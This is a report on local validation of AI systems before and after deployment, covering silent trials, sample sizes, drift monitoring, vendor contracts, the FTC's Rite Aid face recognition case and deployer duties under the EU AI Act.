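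Geneva University Hospitals built a tool that looks for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* on tissue slides. In *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) report that the tool had 100 per cent sensitivity in internal validation, for which they list 103 slides. If 50 of those slides were positive, the tool could still miss up to 5.8 per cent of infected slides. The hospital ran a beta version for about 11 months before completing the clinical validation.

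### Local cases and a reference standard

The sample should resemble the cases the system will handle, so consecutive or randomly chosen cases are safest. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a radiologist at a Swedish hospital recalls that staff reviewed "a hundred or up to a thousand cases" before launch to see how the system performed with their own patients, machines and settings. At 7 per cent prevalence, 100 cases would include about seven patients with the disease, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. A thousand cases would include about 70, which gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

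A department can save labour by adding cases that have the condition to the test set. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, suggest using such enriched sets for testing before launch, with the correct answers taken from experts, laboratory results or later scans. If the added cases are typical, sensitivity and specificity remain usable, but the tester has to recalculate positive predictive value using Bayes' rule and the hospital's real prevalence.

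Police forces often cannot send their data to a developer. *From prototype to deployment*, a framework for law enforcement AI in the EU, therefore calls for validating the system after installation, on the user's premises, with operational data it has not processed before.

The people who supply the reference standard should not see the system's output. In *AI-Enabled regional tele-ECG cloud platform and improving access to cardiovascular diagnosis*, cardiologists in southern China read heart traces without knowing what the AI had recommended. Judged against their readings, the system caught 98 per cent of cases of one severe type of heart attack, but only 33 per cent of its alerts for a common kind of extra heartbeat were correct. When experts disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a consensus of several pathologists, additional laboratory tests or, where they exist, patient outcomes.

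Outcomes can take too long to arrive. The Stanford models predict death within a year, and Lu and colleagues did not want to wait that long. Instead, they messaged doctors to ask whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or two years in primary care, and counted "no" as a true case. In earlier studies, doctors' answers to this question had identified between 12 and 93 per cent of the patients who went on to die. The audit therefore measured how well the models agreed with doctors, which is relevant to choosing patients for a conversation but is weak evidence of how well the models predict death.

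### The silent trial

Testing on old records is the easiest way to start, but it can make a system look better than it is. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, list problems that appear only on live data. An input that is in the record today may have been missing when the system needed it. The live data feed may differ from the research copy, or the result may arrive too late to use. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, exposes these problems without risk to patients.

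*Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* pools studies of AI that detects heart attacks from heart traces. Average sensitivity was 92 per cent in studies that used past records and 66 per cent in those that followed new patients. Positive predictive value fell from 80 to 48 per cent. The two groups covered different algorithms and hospitals, so study design probably explains only part of the gap.

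A system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy also scored lower in a silent trial than on past notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that the system processed 884 notes over three months in 2025. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number between 0 and 1, was 0.76. Its severity rating matched that of human reviewers in 62 per cent of notes.

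Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a length-of-stay prediction model on 1,052 heart patients' admissions over six months in 2024. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the team stored each prediction where clinicians could not see it and totalled the results by month, which can also reveal early drift.

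The method also works outside medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a test of a model for deciding who should get help with rent. In September 2022 the researchers listed the 100 people the model rated most likely to become homeless, while the existing process still determined who got help. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The existing process had missed 17 people who would have received help under the model.

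Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Setting one up for tissue slides requires connecting laboratory records, image storage and computing, so Campanella's team wrote reusable software to do this and installed it at three institutions. Methods still vary widely. In *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced a global review of silent trials, Adelaide University researchers said that no formal guidelines exist and that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

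A silent trial can't show whether a tool saves time or changes decisions, because nobody acts on its output. Silent trials also aren't always possible. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Subgroups, the threshold and the decision

Once the tester has the outputs and reference answers, they fill in the four-cell table, first for all cases and then for each subgroup with enough cases. Lu and colleagues found no difference by sex, but both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". Poor demographic data was one of the main obstacles to the audit. Wong and colleagues checked the second Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no major departure from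 that pattern.

The deployer can then choose a threshold. In the Stanford comparison, Epic's model had a sensitivity of 20 per cent among general hospital patients and Stanford's own model 69 per cent, partly because Epic had set a high threshold to limit false alarms. Epic's model flagged 11 per cent of patients, while Stanford's flagged 38 per cent. A lower threshold would have narrowed the gap in sensitivity but would not have fixed Epic's calibration. Doctors put 2.5 times as many patients in the high-risk group as the Epic model's probabilities implied, compared with 1.5 times for Stanford's model. A threshold that looks best on one sample does so partly by chance, so the tester should confirm it on later cases.

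Awais and Rehman separate changes a hospital can usually make from those it can't. It may be able to adjust a threshold, depending on the product. Retraining or modifying a medical device almost always requires the vendor and a regulator.

A hospital can accept a system with conditions, such as using it only on the scanners or wards where it passed, or adding a human check on certain outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how researchers in England used a silent trial to configure the software and to prepare a safety case, a written argument that a tool is safe enough to use.

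### Monitoring and triggers for retesting

Awais and Rehman recommend that, after launch, a radiology department track the number of alerts, how often radiologists overrule the system, and any changes to scanners or protocols. Alert counts are especially useful because the department can track them without establishing the right answer for each case. If a model flagged 18 per cent of patients in its trial and the hospital sees 1,000 patients a week, chance alone will rarely move the weekly alert rate by more than 2.4 percentage points. A lasting shift of 5 points would justify a retest, though the department could not tell from the shift alone whether the patients or the model had changed.

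The deployer should decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that no universal threshold for drift exists, and treats a new site, instrument, interface or markedly different population as grounds for fresh checks. Systems built on language models have more parts that can change, and *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* adds prompts, task instructions, knowledge sources and permissions to the list. The deployer can rerun a fixed set of test cases after each change, which catches sudden failures but not a gradual change in the patients.

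### How a test can mislead

Checking only the cases that the system flagged leads to an error that researchers call verification bias. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the system raised 110 alerts, 80 of them correct, and missed 20 patients. A hospital that reviews only the alerts will correctly calculate a positive predictive value of 73 per cent. But it will find none of the 20 missed patients, and if it calculates sensitivity from the reviewed cases, it will get 100 per cent instead of 80.

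A deployer can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. If the hospital checks one in ten of the 890 scans without an alert, it should find about two missed patients, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 20, the true total. But it has roughly a one in eight chance of finding none, so it needs a larger sample when misses are the most serious error. Police can avoid the problem by sending volunteers whose identities they know past a face recognition camera, as in a field trial in Chelmsford.

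Awais and Rehman suggest that once a system is live, departments review the cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, since checking every case is unrealistic. This is a good way to find faults, but it cannot measure sensitivity, because the sample excludes tumours that both missed.

The system can also influence the reference standard. At Stanford, doctors answering the question about their patients could see the in-house model's flag in the record but not Epic's scores. The flag may have influenced some of their answers, so the comparison favours Stanford's own model to an unknown degree.

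Vendors may already have seen the test data. A hospital that supplies records for tuning a model has to test it on other patients. The four health systems with the second Epic model did this by using patients who arrived after launch. Test cases that nearly duplicate the training data are also a problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* warns that accuracy looks too high when samples from one patient fall in both the training and test sets, and recommends dividing the data by patient. The deployer should also keep its test cases from the vendor, because otherwise a second round of testing may measure how well the vendor tuned the product to the first. A US federal purchasing rule addresses this problem.

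Successful treatment can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm even in a silent trial, because the trial removes only the model's influence on care. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* gives the example of an emergency patient whom staff rate as urgent and treat quickly. In the homelessness test, 12 of the 100 people on the list received help with rent through the existing process. Some of them may have kept their homes because of that help, and the test would have counted them as false alarms.

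The problem grows once staff act on alerts. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that testers either show that the model did not affect care or keep a comparison group of patients for whom staff see no alerts. It also recommends reporting the share of correct alerts that came before clinicians recognised the patient's problem themselves.

### Testing a closed system

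None of these measurements requires access to the model's code or training data. Wong and colleagues evaluated a proprietary model using its scores and the hospitals' records. A deployer that has the inputs, outputs and times can calculate every cell of the table, compare thresholds, check calibration and see how the system performs when data are missing. It can also submit the same case twice to see whether the answer changes.

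To test a system, the deployer needs its outputs in a usable form. Epic's end-of-life model produced new scores every day at Stanford, but Lu and colleagues could not retrieve past scores and had to use a single day's scores for each setting. If a product shows alerts but not the underlying scores, the deployer can measure accuracy at the current alert threshold but not at others. A log of scores and software versions is therefore worth asking for before signing the contract. Even with a full log, the deployer may not learn why the system fails or which data the vendor trained it on.

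### Scoring generated text

Some language models write summaries or clinical notes instead of giving a yes or no answer. A tester can count the mistakes in this text by breaking it into separate statements and comparing them with a source, such as a recording of the appointment. The mistakes can be omissions (important facts the text leaves out), errors (facts it gets wrong) or inventions (statements with no basis in the source).

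Suppose reviewers list 20 important facts from a recording before they see the note. The note makes 19 statements, of which 17 are correct, one gives the wrong dose and one describes an examination that never took place. Two facts are missing. The omission rate is 2 out of 20, or 10 per cent, and the error and invention rates are each 1 out of 19, or about 5 per cent. The omission rate uses the reviewers' list as its denominator because nobody can find an omission by reading the note alone. Reviewers should also grade severity, since a wrong dose matters more than a missing minor detail.

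*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a careful version of such scoring for suggested diagnoses and orders. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient encounters for $1,000, or $12.50 a review. Each encounter came with either suggestions from one of two models or the real clinician's decisions, and reviewers did not know which. They marked every item they disagreed with and every item they thought was missing. Including the human decisions was important because reviewers will find fault with those too. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per encounter.

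Errors tend to cluster in particular notes, so the number of notes is a safer sample size than the number of statements. If a sample of 100 notes contains no invented medicines, they could still appear in as many as 3 per cent of all notes. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests starting with a silent trial.

### Recurring tests and small deployers

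Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue for recurring local tests in *All models are local*, and their case is strongest for models that use operational data, such as data on how staff deliver care. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also argue against relying on results from a similar hospital, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity, and two hospitals with the same kinds of patients may have very different equipment and routines.

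If a hospital has no past records, they suggest collecting data in a silent trial and using it to tune the model. They cite a model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with a few weeks of data. But a few weeks may be far too short to measure a model's accuracy, even if it is long enough to tune the model. A hospital that tunes the model on data from its silent trial also needs new cases to test it on.

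The main objection is that many deployers can't do all this. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he knew of no US health system capable of the validation needed, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. In England, staff interviewed for Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* doubted that every health setting could sustain the work. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that rural facilities lack dedicated staff, infrastructure and large enough samples.

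The Stanford audit took 115 person-hours, about three working weeks for one person, spread over eight to ten months. A university hospital with researchers on site has the staff for this. Monitoring then continues for as long as the system runs. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that treating monitoring as general IT work can hide whether existing staff have time for it. In *Paying for clinical AI*, Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026) want health systems to count validation and oversight as part of a product's price, since neither appears on the vendor's bill.

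Awais and Rehman say that a department without data scientists should at least collect a representative local test set, define the use, compare the output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard, and check the results for each major scanner and care setting. This requires less specialist help, but it still requires as many cases. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would see 40 cases of a condition that affects 2 per cent of them. It would need about six years to collect 246 cases, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

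Forty cases are still worth checking. A measured sensitivity of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 points, too wide to confirm a vendor's claim. But if the model caught only a third of cases, as Epic's first version did in Michigan, it would miss about 27 of the 40, and the hospital would know within a year that something was badly wrong. Shared laboratories and registries could narrow the margin by pooling cases from many small hospitals, but a good average could hide one hospital where the system fails.

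## How contracts divide the duty to test

A hospital too small to test a system itself may hope that someone further up the supply chain has done so. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, regulate or otherwise deal with one another in AI. It warns that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations produce a system together. The map leaves out private deals, including many of the contracts that settle who has to test what.

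### From the model developer to the deployer

A hypothetical clinic buys a tool that summarises referral letters. At the top of the supply chain, a model developer trains a general language model and tests it on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The developer shares the scores but withholds the training data and much of its internal testing. It has never seen the clinic's letters, and it tells customers in its terms to check the outputs.

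The vendor writes instructions for the model to summarise letters, and tests the result on letters it has collected. It tells buyers that 95 per cent of the summaries contain no serious error. It won't share the letters, which are confidential, or the instructions, which it regards as a trade secret. It also states in its contract that the 95 per cent figure is not a guarantee.

An integrator puts the tool into the clinic's records software, along with a scanner that turns paper letters into text. Its engineers check that each summary reaches the right patient's file, but not whether the summary is correct. If the scanner reads 96 per cent of paper letters correctly, and a misread letter always produces a bad summary, only about 91 per cent of these summaries will be correct (0.96 × 0.95). No company in the chain has measured that figure. The integrator may also add instructions to the model.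 *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how such instructions bias language models, points out that these instructions can significantly change a system's behaviour, and that each organisation in the chain sees only the ones it wrote. A reseller, if there is one, may forward the vendor's brochure without testing anything.

A central purchasing body reads a vendor's documents and puts its tool on an approved list. It may accept the vendor's own attestation, as happened with AI medical scribes in Ontario. The clinic has a 95 per cent accuracy figure and an official approval, but nobody has tested the tool on letters like the clinic's, with their local abbreviations and faxed handwriting.

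In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what each organisation can see its "accountability horizon". Developers often don't know how customers will use a model, and customers often can't find out how the developer trained and tested it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason why companies don't pass knowledge of risks down the chain. It adds that some risks, like the scanning errors in the example, arise only when companies' products interact, so there may be no knowledge to pass on.

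### Warranties and disclaimers

A warranty is a promise about a product that entitles the buyer to a remedy if it proves untrue. An accuracy warranty would turn the vendor's 95 per cent into such a promise, but many AI contracts don't even warrant that the product will work as its documentation describes. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17 per cent of AI contracts included this weaker warranty, compared with 42 per cent of contracts for online software in general. The data come from TermScout, a contract certification company of which Mack has been chief executive, and Mack does not say how many AI contracts they cover. The weaker warranty also helps with accuracy only if the documentation states an error rate.

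Standard terms often disclaim accuracy. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. None gave any assurance of accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties, even to paying customers. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently left users responsible for the correctness of the output. Under OpenAI's terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". In effect, customers must test accuracy in their own setting, without the information that would make testing easier. Treude considers the arrangement coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but less clearly adequate for agents that carry out many steps on their own.

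Pandit and colleagues excluded business accounts. A large hospital group can negotiate better terms than a consumer gets, but a small company or clinic may not be able to. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI providers as typically offering "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts.

According to Mack, vendors argue that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI works with probabilities. That is a good reason not to promise that every output will be right, but a vendor can still promise an error rate, as manufacturers do with defective parts, provided the contract also specifies the conditions under which the parties will measure it.

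### Acceptance tests, audits and publication

An acceptance test is one that a product must pass before the buyer has to pay for it or put it into use. A clause that requires only "95 per cent accuracy" is nearly worthless for a rare condition, because a system that never raises an alert could pass. A usable clause specifies the cases, the reference standard, the threshold and the pass mark. A hospital might require the system to catch at least 80 per cent of 246 consecutive true cases from its own patients, which would put the lower end of the confidence interval at 75 per cent or higher. It might also set a limit on false alerts. The clause should also set out what happens if the product fails. The vendor might get two months to fix it, after which the hospital would retest it on new cases and could cancel without paying if it failed again.

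The contract also has to give the hospital access to the outputs it will evaluate. TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms* says that most AI contract terms do not address audit rights or whether buyers can ask for performance documentation, though TermScout sells contract analysis and gives no count. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, recommends that health systems negotiate for audits by independent reviewers and for access to audit logs, version histories and validation results for subgroups. It says the reviewers do not need unrestricted access to the source code, and the researchers who tested Epic's sepsis models also worked without it. Trade secrecy may justify withholding a model, but it is a weak reason to withhold the scores that the model gave a customer's own patients.

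Some software contracts let customers test the product but forbid them to publish the results. Lawyers call such a ban a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose database benchmark embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. It is unclear how common these bans are in AI contracts. Vendors can reasonably fear that a careless test will damage their reputation. But if the University of Michigan had agreed to such a ban, other hospitals would have had to find the first Epic model's weaknesses themselves instead of learning from Michigan's test.

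### Updates, indemnities and caps

A test result applies only to the version tested. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied reserved the right to change the service without notice. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* lists undefined duties to monitor drift and unenforceable performance guarantees among the contract problems that create risk for clinics. It tells clinics to ask who will validate an update before staff use it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise including a way to revise the agreement after a major model change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that customers update their due-diligence file on the vendor whenever the model version changes.

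Notice of an update may not be enough. The Stanford audit of two end-of-life care models took eight to ten months, so a vendor that updated its model twice a year would replace it before such an audit finished. A hospital also needs time to test the new version while the old one keeps running, and the right to go back to the old one if the new one does worse.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Many indemnities in AI contracts concern copyright and similar rights, and would not cover a missed diagnosis. Mack found that only 33 per cent of AI vendors offered this kind. For claims about personal data, Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) warns that some suppliers are unlikely to give an indemnity and may ask the customer to indemnify them over the data it enters. The two sides may compromise by leaving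 both indemnities out of the contract. Indemnities can also have conditions. Treude notes that OpenAI's indemnity for business customers does not apply if they disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features.

A liability cap limits what the vendor pays if it loses a claim. Mack reports caps in 88 per cent of AI contracts and 81 per cent of online software contracts, so they are ordinary in software sales. The Anthropic consumer terms that Treude examined capped liability at the amount the customer had paid or $100, whichever was greater.

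A contract can divide tasks, access to information and liability between the parties, but *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) stresses that the contract cannot change the role the Act gives each party based on the facts.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition from two vendors that both disclaimed its accuracy. The FTC's complaint in federal court (2023) describes what followed in unusual detail. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, and the case ended in a settlement.

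Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, most of them suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. Cameras captured shoppers' faces, and the software compared them with the list. If the similarity score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen in consultation with its vendors, staff received a phone alert that generally didn't include the score. For most people on the list, staff were told to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

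The first vendor's contract with Rite Aid made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the face recognition and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked whether anyone had tested the product. Rite Aid piloted it in a few stores, an obvious chance to test its accuracy locally, but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

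According to the complaint, by the time Rite Aid changed vendors, it knew or should have known that the first product had produced numerous false alerts. It again did not ask for test results, and received none, before piloting and then fully adopting the second product. The second vendor's alerts included a notice that the match was only "probable" and that the technology could not guarantee correct matches.

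Poor photographs made errors more likely. The first vendor had told Rite Aid that a watchlist entry was not useful without a good photograph. Rite Aid wrote rules requiring even lighting and a face turned towards the camera, but regularly broke them. Staff took images from security cameras and mobile phones, and sometimes photographed a video screen. One employee told the vendor that most of the watchlist images from the cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. Even if Rite Aid had obtained a vendor's validation on clear photographs, the results would have been a poor guide to the system's accuracy in these stores.

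In one five-day period, a single enrolment set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country, and staff asked some of the shoppers to leave. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another enrolment in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had created the enrolment. More than 2,000 came so soon after a distant alert for the same enrolment that one person could not plausibly have caused both. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

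These numbers are not enough to calculate an error rate. The Bronx enrolment accounted for nearly 5 per cent of all alerts in its period, which implies a total of somewhat more than 20,000. Company policy required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but they failed to do so for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The first vendor's product had no way to record outcomes. The positive predictive value is therefore unknown. The sensitivity is also unknown, because the complaint gives no count of watchlisted people who walked in without triggering an alert.

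WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reported that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the FTC's allegations, which the company said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. In a fuller version of the statement in SDM, a security trade magazine, Rite Aid also said it had stopped using facial recognition before the FTC's investigation began. The FTC said the technology was used in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020.

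A federal court entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its own order, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, on 5 March. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's order bans the company for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its stores and online, and requires it to delete the images and any models derived from them.

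If Rite Aid uses any biometric surveillance system that the ban does not cover, it must test the system before deployment and at least once a year. The tests must "materially replicate" the conditions of actual use, including how the company captures images and what its staff do. They must measure the error rate using evidence other than the system's own output, such as identity documents. They must also measure any significant differences between demographic groups. Rite Aid must require its vendors by contract to supply the information it needs to assess the risks. It may not deploy a system without competent and reliable scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate.

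These terms require a local accuracy test and a contract that supports it, but they bind only Rite Aid. The FTC used the case to urge companies that deploy such systems to test and monitor them in real-world settings. It did not sue either of Rite Aid's vendors, and the complaint does not name them. In the Workado case, the FTC pursued a vendor for advertising an accuracy figure it could not support. A vendor that makes no promise about accuracy is harder to pursue in that way.

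### Who is best placed to test

Rite Aid's vendors were in the best position to know how their software matched faces, and a vendor can spread the cost of a test over all its customers. But Rite Aid controlled the cameras, photographs and staff, and it had the actual cases to test on. An independent laboratory would have had less stake in a good result, but it would have needed access to both the software and the stores. Someone would also have had to pay it, and a laboratory that depends on vendors for business loses some of its independence.

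Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody in the supply chain knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. Their argument explains why errors are hard to diagnose and fix more convincingly than it explains why nobody counts them. During its pilot, Rite Aid could have checked a sample of alerts against shoppers' identity documents without knowing anything about the algorithm. But it would have needed the vendor's help to learn whether the algorithm, the threshold or the photographs had caused the errors.

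*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's knowledge, control, capacity to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. Under this approach, Rite Aid's vendors might have had to measure how quickly errors increase as photographs get worse, and Rite Aid might have had to measure errors in its own stores. That division seems sensible, but each party may still find it cheaper to skip its share.

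Suppose 50 hospitals use the same tool, and a local test costs $30,000 at each. At any one hospital, there is a 10 per cent chance that the tool works badly and causes $500,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $50,000 per hospital. A test would reveal the problem in time to prevent all of the harm, so it is worth its price. The table shows what each party would gain or lose by paying for the test at one hospital.

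| | Share of the harm | Expected loss without a test | Net result of paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | $400,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 gain |
| Hospital | $80,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 loss |
| Vendor, protected by a liability cap | $20,000 | $2,000 | $28,000 loss |
| Purchasing body | $0 | $0 | $30,000 loss |
| All parties together | $500,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 gain |

Only the patients would gain by paying for the test, but they are not parties to the contract and probably don't know the tool exists. The hospital and the vendor would not test even if they split the bill, because testing would save them only $10,000 combined.

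If the fault instead lies in the model itself and would affect all 50 hospitals alike, a single test would be enough to find it. The vendor's expected loss across all its customers would be $100,000, so it would pay $30,000 for the test. This may help explain why a vendor will validate a product once but not at every site. If the vendor did not test, the hospitals could split the bill at $600 each and save $8,000 each. But any one of them would do better still by letting the others pay, and a ban on publishing results would make it harder for them to cooperate.

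A contract or a law can change these incentives. If the vendor had to pay for all the harm, a $30,000 local test would reduce what it owed by $50,000, so it would have a reason to test. It might instead raise its price or stop selling to hospitals where the tool was likely to do badly. Some legal scholars favour strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even without proof that it was careless. Others favour enterprise liability, which makes a business answer for the harms its activities cause. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors had already prompted both arguments. Either kind of liability would usually depend on the victim knowing that something went wrong. A shopper whom staff order out of a store knows this, but a patient whose sepsis alert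 never fired may not.

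## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act will require the vendor of a high-risk AI system to test its accuracy before sale, regardless of the contract. The customer will also have duties, but they mostly concern how it uses and monitors the system. Both sets of duties start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

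The provider, usually the vendor, is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The product category covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most AI systems are not high-risk, so most of the duties described below do not apply to their vendors and buyers.

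### What the provider must test and disclose

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical minimum, so a company that makes exam-marking software could decide in advance that its grades must match an examiner's on at least 95 per cent of scripts, or on only 85 per cent. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the system must maintain throughout its life. The 2026 amendment did not change this wording, as shown in Osborne Clarke's line-by-line markup, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

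Article 10(4) comes closest to addressing use at a new site. It requires the provider's data to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends the system to be used. The duty goes only as far as the intended purpose requires, and the provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that advertises its exam software for the whole EU therefore takes on more work than one that limits it to French secondary schools.

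Article 10 doesn't require a provider to test at each customer's site. A provider could collect good data from 20 hospitals across Europe and then sell to a twenty-first. Even if it did everything the article requires, differences between hospitals could remain as large as those in the thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model.

The provider must then disclose what it found. Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the test data and the system's performance for particular groups of people. A buyer with this information would know far more than a reader of the US public summaries of AI medical devices, most of which omit even the number of test sites. How much more the buyer learns will depend on how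 providers interpret "where appropriate".

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. It must keep technical documentation that an authority can ask to see, but no outside body checks the accuracy tests before the sale. If a medical device already needs an outside assessment, the assessor must also check it against the AI requirements.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, for as long as the system is in use. Deployers may supply some of that data, but the article doesn't entitle the provider to demand error counts from them, and many deployers won't have any.

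### What the deployer must do

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to make sure they use the system according to its instructions. They must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

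A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Rite Aid's watchlist of poor photographs is the kind of problem this rule addresses. But the rule doesn't cover the system's error rate, so a shop could use only sharp, well-lit photographs and still not know how many of its alerts were wrong.

Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first. These rules are sensible for faults that somebody notices, but staff are unlikely to notice when a sepsis alarm fails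 to go off unless someone later compares the patients who had sepsis with the alerts.

Deployers may have the records needed to check a system's accuracy, because they must keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. Article 26 does not require anyone to compare those logs with the correct answers. Six months may also be too short for some checks, such as those of the end-of-life models at Stanford, which predicted whether patients would die within a year.

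### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess, before they start using a system, how it may affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. This applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most Annex III uses. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A public hospital does not have to do this assessment for a system classed as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

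The deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and the "specific risks of harm" to those people. It also describes its human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

Article 27 does not require the assessment to include an error rate on local cases, though that would be the most useful fact in it. Deployers must take the provider's information into account when they describe the risks. In similar cases, they can rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has already done. A town could therefore complete the assessment using the vendor's accuracy figure and a careful description of its own procedures.

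The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will try the draft on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers may need the help, because *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

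A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not list Article 27 among the provisions that carry this fine, so each member state decides the penalty for breaching it.

### Whether a deployer must measure accuracy before use

No article expressly requires deployers to measure a system's accuracy on their own cases before using it, though other articles arguably imply this duty. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively, and deployers' duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

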